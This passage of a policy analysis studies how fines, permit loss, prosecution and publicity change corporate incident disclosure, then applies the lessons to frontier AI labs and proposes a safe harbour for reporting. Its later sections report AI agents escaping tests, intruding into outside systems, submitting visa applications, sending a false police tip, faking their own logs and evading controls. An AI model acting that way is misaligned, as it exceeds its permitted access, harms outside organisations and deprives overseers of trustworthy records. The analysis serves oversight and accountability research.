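None of these cases shows a competitor coming forward because of someone else's penalty.

### What each penalty seems to have done

The evidence that penalties changed what firms disclosed is weakest for fines. The case closest to a clean test is Fiat Chrysler, which filed the same type of reports with NHTSA as Honda and faced the same maximum fine, but admitted its omissions only after the agency had noticed them.

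Of the penalties, the suspension of Cruise's permits was followed most quickly by a change in disclosure. Cruise publicly acknowledged the dragging in a blog post minutes later. But the DMV's order was about to make the dragging public anyway, so Cruise may have acknowledged it only because it could no longer keep it quiet. Publishing the investigation and amending old reports are better evidence of candour, and Cruise did both under new leaders while federal investigators were examining the company.

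The effect of prosecuting individuals is even harder to assess. The jury convicted Joseph Sullivan almost five years after Uber had disclosed the breach, so the verdict cannot have prompted the disclosure. The case against Boeing's pilot ended in an acquittal, which is unlikely to have deterred anyone.

A consent order that adds reporting requirements increases disclosure whether or not the firm becomes more candid. Cruise, for example, had to send NHTSA data every 90 days. Such an order can also make later omissions easier to find, because an outside auditor or a quarterly comparison of records gives the regulator a way to check the firm's reports.

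Market losses can also push a company to withhold disclosure. Yahoo had a sale to Verizon to protect while it kept quiet about its breach, and Verizon cut the price only after Yahoo disclosed the breach. Buyers and investors may also punish an honest company almost as heavily as a secretive one if they cannot separate the loss caused by the incident from the loss caused by the silence.

The penalties also arrived together, so changes in disclosure can't be attributed to any single one. Cruise lost its permits, its chief executive and a quarter of its staff within eight weeks, and Uber and Yahoo also faced several pressures at once. Cruise, Uber and Boeing all changed leaders, and new leaders may disclose more simply because they weren't responsible for the omissions. Separating these influences requires data on many firms.

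### American plants that reported themselves

The most relevant data come from environmental law. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its Audit Policy, which reduces fines for companies that report their own violations. A company that discovers a violation through systematic checks can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it reports the violation within 21 days, corrects it and prevents a repeat. If it finds the violation by chance but meets the other conditions, the punitive part is reduced by 75%. In either case, the company must still pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule. The policy does not cover violations that caused serious harm or those a company discloses after the agency has announced an inspection.

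Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the EPA's self-disclosure policy between 1997 and 2003 (Toffel and Short, 2007, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*). *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that plants were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or selected them for closer scrutiny. The EPA sometimes announced that scrutiny in advance. For example, it wrote to small steel mills offering them a chance to report violations before it and the states increased inspections.

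*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) similarly found that hazardous waste facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators inspected them often than if they were unlikely to be inspected. But a comparison of 551 companies that used the policy in 1999 and 2000 with 551 that the EPA had caught found no evidence that inspections or enforcement encouraged disclosure.

These studies are unusually useful here because they measure disclosure directly. Their main weakness is that regulators inspect plants they suspect of violations rather than choosing them at random. Those plants probably have more violations to disclose, so the violations themselves could explain part of the link between inspections and disclosure.

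The violations that plants disclosed were also mostly small (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, 2002). Stafford cites later work by Pfaff and Sanchirico on cases from 1994 to 1999, in which failures of reporting or record-keeping made up over 90% of the disclosed violations. This is partly because of the policy's design. A company must still repay what it saved through the violation, so the discount is worth most when it saved little, and the worst violations do not qualify. Pfaff and Sanchirico also suspected that some firms disclosed minor violations to distract inspectors from larger problems.

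Such a tactic could work, because disclosure did lead to fewer inspections. Stafford found this for hazardous waste, and Toffel and Short found it under the Clean Air Act. Plants with poor records gained most in Stafford's data, while plants with good records gained most in Toffel and Short's. Toffel and Short also found that plants that disclosed had better compliance records afterwards, which is some evidence against widespread trickery. But those records may partly reflect leniency, since inspectors may cite a plant for less if they think well of it.

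Judging by the environmental evidence, closer scrutiny probably increases the number of incident reports, but nobody has shown that it makes companies disclose the facts they most want to hide.

### Naming workplace safety violators

Publicity is a penalty that costs regulators little money to impose, and it can influence companies other than the one named. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, began issuing press releases about employers that received large fines, generally at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions.

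In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson used this cutoff as a natural experiment. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first was likely to appear in a press release. If workplaces near the first employer then behaved differently from those near the second, the publicity was probably the reason.

After OSHA named a company in a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other companies within about three miles, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of Johnson's study. An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%, so the press release had roughly one and a half times that effect on workplaces nobody had visited. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to match one press release. In later slides, Johnson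 (2022) reported that the effect reached employers in the same industry up to 50 kilometres away and was larger where local newspapers were strong. It was also much larger where unions were strong, and the association's summary says employers in areas with weak unions did not improve at all.

This is the best-designed of the studies, but it measures compliance, not disclosure. OSHA's inspectors found the violations, and employers responded by making their workplaces safer. The study does support the idea that punishing one firm can change how others behave, which Honda's fine seems not to have done. This may be because workplace hazards are easier to check. A factory manager who reads about a missing guard rail can inspect his own that afternoon, whereas Fiat Chrysler would have had to audit years of claims to find out what was missing from its reports.

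### Aviation reports with protection from punishment

Publicity had the opposite effect in Danish aviation, where it applied to voluntary reports. In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced its aviation regulator to reveal what was in incident reports. A director at the regulator recalled in Christensen (2007), *Learning from Incidents*, that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. Danish crews could avoid bad publicity by not reporting incidents, whereas American employers had to fix their workplaces to avoid it because OSHA had its own inspectors.

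Since August 2001, Danish law has made it illegal not to report a flight safety problem, but has barred officials from releasing the reports or using them to prosecute the people who filed them. Reports of flight incidents rose by more than 75% in the first two years, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About a quarter concerned air traffic control, including a type of incident that had previously gone unreported.

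Most of the 75% rise in Danish reports over two years probably reflects a greater readiness to report, since flying is unlikely to have become that much more dangerous. But if reports had stayed at their 1998 level until the new law, the rise would have brought them back to only about 88% of the 1996 figure. Much of the law's effect may therefore have been to reverse the fall in reporting caused by publication. The law also introduced a duty to report, confidentiality and immunity all at once, so we cannot tell from these figures which of them mattered most.

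The improvement lasted. The regulator received an average of 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007. After the reports drew attention to private pilots straying onto runways, it ran a safety campaign. Recorded cases rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. Total reporting held steady, so private pilots probably did stray onto runways less often.

American air traffic controllers gained similar protection under a programme the FAA introduced in the late 2000s. NASA, which runs the older confidential system, has received copies of their reports since November 2009. Controllers sent NASA at most 1,689 reports a year between 2001 and 2009, but filed 8,474 under the new programme in 2010 (Rosenkrans, 2012, *Voluntary Revelations*).

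The FAA's official count of controller errors also rose 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in 2010. The agency attributed most of the increase to better reporting. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General tested that explanation in *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013). Centres that guide high-altitude flights had used an automatic error detector for years, so their count depended much less on honest reporting. Their count still rose 39%, which suggests that controllers were making more mistakes.

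The audit's figures allow a further check.

| | 2009 | 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres with long-standing automatic detection | 353 | 489 | +39% |
| All other facilities | 881 | 1,398 | +59% |
| All other facilities, without 147 landings that the FAA reclassified as errors | 881 | 1,251 | +42% |

Excluding the reclassified landings, errors rose almost as much where a machine counted them as they did elsewhere, so the official count offers little evidence of greater candour. Yet controllers' confidential reports had reached five times their earlier peak, far more than a 39% rise in errors could explain. Both can be true because about half of the confidential reports described events that never entered the FAA's main database. Controllers became more willing to report problems to the protected programme, but their managers did not necessarily hear about them.

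### When penalties reduced reporting

In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in poor visibility because its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Dutch prosecutors brought a case against three controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Reporting still fell by half, according to figures from the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol cited by the aviation journalist Moxon. Eurocontrol had an interest in the argument because it was campaigning against such prosecutions. A single before-and-after comparison also cannot rule out other causes, though the fall was as large as Denmark's.

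Rewards for low incident counts can do similar harm. Managers at the FAA's radar facility near Dallas received bonuses for low error counts. AINonline (2008) reported that between November 2005 and July 2007 the managers misclassified 62 events, most involving airliners, as pilot errors or non-events. The facility misclassified 25% of its cases, compared with 3% at other large facilities. The FAA later moved investigations from individual facilities to regional teams, partly because of this episode.

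The Dutch prosecution punished people for the incident itself. In the first section's calculation, this raised R, the loss from reporting honestly, as did the Dallas bonuses. Sullivan's conviction and Cruise's fines punished concealment, which raises F. The aviation evidence is a good reason not to prosecute staff for mistakes they report, but it doesn't show that penalties for hiding incidents reduce reporting, though frightened employees may not distinguish between the two kinds of penalty.

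Nearly all of this evidence is about individual pilots, controllers and a few managers. A company's lawyers may respond differently, because immunity for an engineer does not protect the company from lawsuits or lost customers.

### Late breach notices in Europe

Before May 2018, British organisations were advised but not required to report data breaches. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied to Britain as a member state, then introduced a 72-hour reporting deadline and large potential fines. Pinsent Masons' *GDPR 72 hour reporting window* reports that notices to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, increased almost fivefold between April and June. Breaches cannot have multiplied that quickly, so the new rules must have changed organisations' behaviour. The law firm attributed part of the increase to fear of fines,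 which led organisations to report "just in case". The ICO closed 7,771 matters in nine months as needing no further action.

The duty to report and the threat of a fine began on the same day, so their effects cannot be separated using these figures. The figures do show how punctual the reports were.

| Notices to the ICO | Number | Share too late for the 72-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from the year to April 2018, before the limit applied | 182 | 75% |
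| May 2018 to autumn 2020 | 21,705 | 34% |
| From 2019 onwards | 32,541 | 37% |

The first row comes from an analysis by the security firm Redscan, which the technology site Verdict reported. Computer Weekly's *ICO data raises doubts over UK firms' ability to manage breaches* adds that most of those earlier reports were both late and incomplete. The other rows come from two tallies by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *One in three personal data breaches are reported "late" to ICO* (2020) and the later *More than one third of personal data breaches reported late to ICO*.

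Punctuality improved when the rules changed and then stopped improving. The last two periods overlap, so the small rise from 34% to 37% is not a reliable trend. The law allowed fines of up to £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, but the ICO had issued none for lateness in the period the later tally covers. In 2023 local government bodies missed the deadline in 51% of cases and regulators in 47%, according to Decision Marketing's *British businesses still failing on GDPR breach reporting*.

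Figures on late notices leave out breaches that nobody reported. Dutch lawmakers expected about 66,000 notices a year under their own law, but the regulator received 20,881 in 2018. The European managing director of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, considered underreporting the most likely explanation for the gap (IAPP, 2019). He also noted that the estimate had been somewhat too high, and that the 20,881 notices probably included weaknesses that had not led to a breach.

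Deadlines seem to influence when companies notify the people affected by a breach. Many US states allow 30 to 60 days, and *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) cites American notification letters showing that companies took, on average, the maximum time the law allowed. A shorter limit might therefore speed up notices even without many fines, although a company with only three days will know less about what happened.

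### Discovery against the size of the fine

The first section's calculation implies that the chance of discovery should matter at least as much as the size of the fine. Suppose honestly reporting an incident costs a company $100 million. If the company hides the incident and is caught, it bears that cost plus another $200 million. With a 20% chance of discovery, hiding has an expected cost of $60 million, so the company hides the incident. Doubling the added loss to $400 million raises the expected cost of hiding to $100 million, the same as reporting. Doubling the chance of discovery to 40% instead raises it to $120 million, because that doubles the expected cost of the incident as well as the expected penalty.

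Most of the evidence suggests that the chance of discovery affects disclosure more than the size of the fine does, but none of the studies varied the two separately, so they don't test this directly. American plants disclosed more when inspectors were active. Amir, Levi and Livne found that listed companies tend to disclose a cyberattack once investors suspect one. Honda's fine showed other carmakers what underreporting could cost them but did not make discovery more likely, and Fiat Chrysler did not come forward.

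In the British figures, a third of organisations gave notice late, even though the chance of discovery is close to 100% because the notice itself shows that it is late. They could reasonably ignore the chance of being fined. This suggests that discovery deters only if a penalty usually follows, and that under the GDPR a very large maximum fine did not make up for how unlikely a fine was.

Cruise fits the prediction poorly because it kept quiet even though discovery was almost certain. Inspections and fines can influence a company only if someone there compares the risks before deciding what to say.

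Denmark increased reporting without hiring more inspectors, by making it illegal not to report and protecting the people who filed reports. In letters to steel mills, the EPA offered lower penalties for disclosing violations and warned that inspectors were coming. Short and Toffel found that plants under this kind of targeted pressure were more likely to disclose.

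## Which of these penalties could work on frontier labs

Most frontier labs need no permit to train or release a model, and an AI agent that misbehaves inside a lab may leave no victim to complain. The penalties that regulators used on carmakers, robotaxi firms and companies with data breaches would therefore not all work equally well on frontier labs. Some would require new regulatory powers or much larger sums, and all of them depend on someone discovering that a disclosure was incomplete or misleading.

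### How labs differ from older industries

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI development with civilian nuclear power, aviation and life-science research that could be misused, arguing that all of them pose extreme risks to national security. It proposes mandatory incident reports for AI models after deployment. The comparison is reasonable for the scale of possible harm, but less so for how people discover that harm. A plane crash leaves wreckage and brings in investigators with legal powers, while an agent that enters a server may leave only log entries, many of them on the lab's own computers. A rule limited to deployed models could also miss escapes from internal tests, such as the one that began the Hugging Face intrusion.

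In other ways, labs are easier to oversee. There are only a handful of them, so a regulator could examine each one far more closely than the US Environmental Protection Agency could examine the thousands of plants it covers. An agent's actions are also digital, so a lab can keep a nearly complete record of them. But a Stanford group found that only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents (cited in CalMatters, 2025).

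| Penalty or pressure | What it depended on in older cases | Position at a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Permit loss | Cruise needed a permit to operate | Most labs need none |
| Fine | A duty to report, and a fine large enough to matter | Narrow duties; US fines worth minutes of revenue |
| Prosecution of an individual | An open inquiry, and a person who knew and hid the facts | Open inquiries into OpenAI, but none into most incidents |
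| Discovery | Victims, inspectors or a second set of records | Some incidents leave no outside trace |

### Substitutes for a permit

The EU's power to remove a model from its market is the closest equivalent to a permit suspension. The lab would lose its European sales of the model, but customers who had nothing to do with the incident would also lose access, so officials may hesitate to use this power. Removal would have little effect on a research model that the lab never sells. A narrower restriction, such as a ban on certain hacking tests until the lab has fixed its test environment, would be easier to impose and would address the problem more directly. California is seeking roughly this kind of order against OpenAI, but needs a judge to grant it.

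Government contracts offer a faster route because they need no new law. An agency could make prompt incident reports a condition of buying a lab's models and stop buying if the lab breaks that condition. This would only influence labs that want the business, and an agency that relies on a model would disrupt its own work by giving it up. Officials could also threaten to stop buying in disputes that have nothing to do with safety.

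Another possible penalty is expulsion from an industry self-regulatory organisation. In October, the White House launched an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may allow industry leaders to set up such an organisation for safety and security standards. Membership would work like a permit if customers, insurers or the government refused to deal with non-members. Otherwise, an expelled lab could carry on as before. Members would also be judging their competitors, and might all prefer lenient rules.

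### Fines against a lab's revenue

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. That is about $128,000 a minute. The table compares maximum fines with that rate.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| California, New York and Illinois, one first violation each | $3 million | 23 minutes |
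| EU, 3% of $5.6 billion | $168 million | 22 hours |
| EU, 3% of $68 billion | $2,040 million | 11 days |

The EU appears twice because the AI Act limits fines based on turnover in the preceding financial year, and labs grow quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If that was typical of the year, its 2025 revenue was about $5.6 billion, and a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed $168 million. A year at the 2026 rate would bring in $68 billion and raise the limit to about $2 billion.

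A $2 billion fine would hurt a company that made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, but it would still be too small to deter labs from hiding the incidents that are hardest to discover. If honest reporting would cost a lab $100 million and the lab sees a 2% chance of being caught if it stays silent, the extra penalty would have to exceed $4.9 billion, by the calculation in the first section.

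*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. But courts have not settled whether the developer or the user of an agent is responsible for the damage it does. Liability also has a mixed effect on disclosure, because a lab that hides an incident risks larger damages later, but reporting it gives the victim grounds to sue. A near miss has no victim, so it produces no lawsuit unless someone claims that the company misled them.

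### Personal liability

Prosecutors won a conviction against Uber's security chief because he knew about the breach and took steps to hide the facts from an open federal inquiry. OpenAI's staff now face an open federal inquiry too, but most incidents at most labs happen when no inquiry is open.

It is also hard to find one person who knew everything. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage had not heard about the agents' message board, and at Cruise a paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote the federal report. Lawmakers could therefore require a named executive to sign each incident report and a quarterly statement that the lab has no other reportable incidents. Chief executives of listed US companies already certify their financial reports this way. An executive who might be prosecuted for a false signature has good reason to ask every team what it has seen. To keep executives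 from choosing not to know, the statement should describe whom they asked and which logs their staff searched.

### Who could discover an incident inside a lab

Organisations don't always notice when an agent breaks into them, and those that notice something odd may not suspect an AI lab. Hugging Face caught its intruders, but Services Australia did not. Hoefer describes two cases that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, a model that was meant to fill in a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over the summer. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October.

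Better attribution would help in such cases, and GovAI recommends more reliable ways to establish which agent was responsible for an action. If the agents that disrupted RubyGems in May had carried a traceable identifier, RubyGems volunteers could have contacted OpenAI that week instead of learning the source from researchers in September. Agents that evade their controls might remove an identifier, so it would work best if the lab's network added it to outgoing traffic.

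Outside researchers found the RubyGems and German website incidents, but the law gives them little support. Under SB 53's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, California's emergency services office must review developers' incident reports but only "may" review reports from the public. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent reporting in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They note that soon after the Hugging Face intrusion, developers identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. They also point to agents built on freely available models, for which perhaps no lab has logs. University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that such models could power a self-spreading worm.

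#### Whistleblowers

Employees are the most likely witnesses to an incident that stays inside the lab. If five engineers know about one, and each has a 1% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. If better protection raised each engineer's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one would report it would rise to about 23%. For a lab that would lose $100 million by reporting honestly, the penalty needed to make silence unprofitable would then fall from $1.9 billion to about $340 million. At Cruise, 77 employees were in the incident channel, so even a 1% chance for each would have meant a 54% chance of at least one report. These figures are rough because colleagues influence each other, but they show why a lab that wanted to hide an incident would tell as few people as possible.

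According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities, including a missing incident report or a misleading safety statement. But if the employee reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, the act protects only staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. California officials think the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable, so an engineer who revealed something similar would probably have to rely on that narrower protection.

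SB 53 does not protect contractors and outside evaluators, although labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' complaint that late amendments reduced the number of people the law covers. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which Anthropic earns in under five seconds. A lawsuit is the more serious threat, because an employee can sue for damages and the law then shifts the burden of proof to the employer.

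Many staff seem willing to speak. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local. But signing a letter with 1,000 colleagues is much safer than reporting an employer alone. Staff also need to know what the law covers, and *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives them a summary of the California and EU rules.

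#### Logs and outside investigators

In October three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. They ask labs to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, and reconstruct what their agents did. The guidance also covers near misses and incidents that affect nobody outside the lab, which the state laws mostly leave out. GovAI goes further and wants the law to specify the data that labs must keep.

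Retention periods matter because labs find incidents late. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare intrusion, and Anthropic took about two months to notice the police tip. A lab that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the evidence in both cases. Labs should also keep logs where agents can't access them, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs.

Someone independent then has to read what labs disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts labs to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while empowering the government to verify what they say. For incidents, verification is the weaker part of the law. LawAI notes that the emergency services office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. GovAI's proposal for independent investigations of serious incidents would help, provided the investigators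 set their own scope. The researchers who studied the Hugging Face intrusion could not fully do so, because they had to agree not to judge OpenAI's safeguards.

Because there are so few frontier labs, a regulator could also inspect a sample of test runs at each one every quarter. Inspectors would do better to concentrate on runs in which an agent attempted something forbidden or a monitoring system raised an alert, because labs do billions of runs and a purely random sample would miss rare events.

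### The dispute over leniency

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) warned that as long as reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Later events support this warning. Anthropic itself told the government about the visa applications. The State Department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. On 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosures, the Super Intelligence Force declared that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", though Eastland notes that it did not specify the consequences. California's case against OpenAI also draws on the company's own publications.

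Hoefer points out that a candid report is useful to opponents because it may show what engineers knew and when. Other labs need the same details to prevent a repeat. GovAI therefore recommends pilot safe harbours to encourage "candid, early reporting".

Critics of the labs can answer that voluntary accounts have been neither candid nor early. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other firms often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion and then gave it wrong information about credentials. Its first statement on Hugging Face left out the warning signs from May. Philadelphia's police criticised Anthropic's delay too. If labs received leniency for disclosures like these,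 they could keep choosing what to disclose and when, and face lighter penalties.

The labs have asked for stricter rules, but mostly on matters other than disclosure. In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Its examples were requiring labs to monitor their most advanced models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and strengthening cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had earlier opposed SB 53, so this was a real change of position. Mandatory monitoring would help a lab notice an incident sooner, but would not by itself make the lab tell a victim sooner. OpenAI was already expanding its own monitoring, so the rule might be less of a burden to it than to its competitors.

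The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the labs' joint safety body, wants governments to treat information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as separate tools. This could narrow the dispute, because a lab could warn its competitors about a weakness through a protected channel while its duty to report to regulators and victims remained enforceable. But a lab might treat warning its competitors as a substitute for those reports.

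A company's claim to protection when it reports an incident also depends on whether it was the target or the cause. In November the White House task force discussed how banks, energy firms and other critical infrastructure providers could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, as well as national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Protecting the target of an attack is easy to justify. A lab whose own agent carried out the attack is more like a factory that reports its own pollution, and the US Environmental Protection Agency still makes such factories repay whatever they saved by breaking the rules.

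Critics are right about the labs' record, and GovAI is right about the incentive. The two positions conflict only if a lab earns leniency just for volunteering some information. If a reduced penalty required a prompt and complete report, most of the disclosures that the critics complain about would not have qualified.

### How a safe harbour could work

SB 53 has what lawyers call a safe harbor, but it covers labs that meet an equivalent federal standard and offers no leniency for coming forward (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A safe harbor for incident reports could combine the environmental agency's conditions with the deadlines in newer AI rules.

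| Term | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Who qualifies | A lab that reports before any outsider has linked the incident to it |
| First notice | Within 72 hours of any employee recognising that an agent has escaped a test or entered an outside system; sent to the regulator and every affected organisation |
| Full report | Within 30 days, then updates every four weeks until the lab has resolved the incident |
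| Forgiven if on time | 80% of the regulator's fine for the incident |
| Forgiven if late but unprompted | 50% of that fine |
| Never forgiven | Compensation to victims, repair costs, incidents that kill or injure, repeats of the same failure, missing logs, false or knowingly incomplete statements |

The 72-hour clock starts when any employee learns of an incident, because warnings at OpenAI, Cruise and Blackbaud did not reach the right people. A lab would lose part of its discount if a team kept a discovery to itself, which gives managers a reason to make escalation easy. The first notice can be short. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice when a detailed report would interfere with the response, followed later by a thorough account. The full report could answer the questions they raised about Hugging Face, such as how secure the test environment was, how the lab detected the breach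 and whether it had seen anything similar before. OpenAI could not have answered the last question fully without mentioning what happened in May.

Private lawsuits are the hardest of these penalties to get right, because if plaintiffs could quote the full report, the lab's lawyers would write it as cautiously as possible. One compromise would keep the lab's written analysis out of court but leave the logs available as evidence, so that victims could still prove what happened.

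### Three labs under the safe harbour

Suppose a lab faces a $100 million fine for weak safeguards, and repairs, compensation and lost customers would cost another $50 million once the incident became known. A lab caught hiding facts pays a further $400 million and receives no discount. The chance of discovery is 20%. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, ignoring any separate fine for lateness.

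| What the lab does | No safe harbour | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Reports fully and on time | $150 million | $70 million |
| Reports fully but late | $150 million | $100 million |
| Says nothing | $110 million | $110 million |
| Reports on time but omits a fact that would cost it $30 million in customers | $206 million | $142 million |

Without the safe harbour, the lab's cheapest choice is silence. With it, a prompt and full report costs $40 million less than silence.

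The late lab resembles OpenAI in the Medicare case. OpenAI missed a 72-hour deadline by 26 days, but it reported an intrusion that Australia had not noticed. Without a discount, a lab that had missed the deadline would have good reason never to report, because reporting would cost it $150 million and staying silent would cost $110 million. Forgiving half the fine would make a late report slightly cheaper than silence, and a prompt report would still save another $30 million. OpenAI would lose the discount over its mistaken statement about the credentials only if it knew the statement was wrong, or learned this later and did not correct it.

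The lab that omits a key fact does worst, at $142 million. But if the chance of discovering the omission fell below about 6%, leaving the fact out would be cheaper than disclosing everything. The regulator therefore has to investigate some reports at random, including those that look minor.

Leniency alone cannot get labs to disclose incidents that almost nobody could discover. Even if the regulator forgave the whole fine, an honest lab would still bear the other $50 million. Staying silent would cost less whenever the chance of discovery was below about 9%, as it probably is for many near misses inside a lab. Whistleblower protections and log inspections would have to raise that chance before leniency could work.

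A safe harbour also works only if the fine it reduces is substantial. California's maximum is $1 million, so an 80% discount would save Anthropic at most $800,000, or about six minutes' revenue. The EU could forgive larger fines, but neither it nor California can waive the other's penalties. A lab might also stay out of a voluntary scheme, as nearly all US railroads did in the case Wei and Heim describe.

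A pilot, as GovAI suggests, would be sensible because nobody knows how labs would respond. The number of reports would be a poor measure of success, since labs could file many trivial ones, as some American factories seem to have done. Inspectors could instead search a sample of each lab's logs for serious incidents and count how many the lab had already reported.
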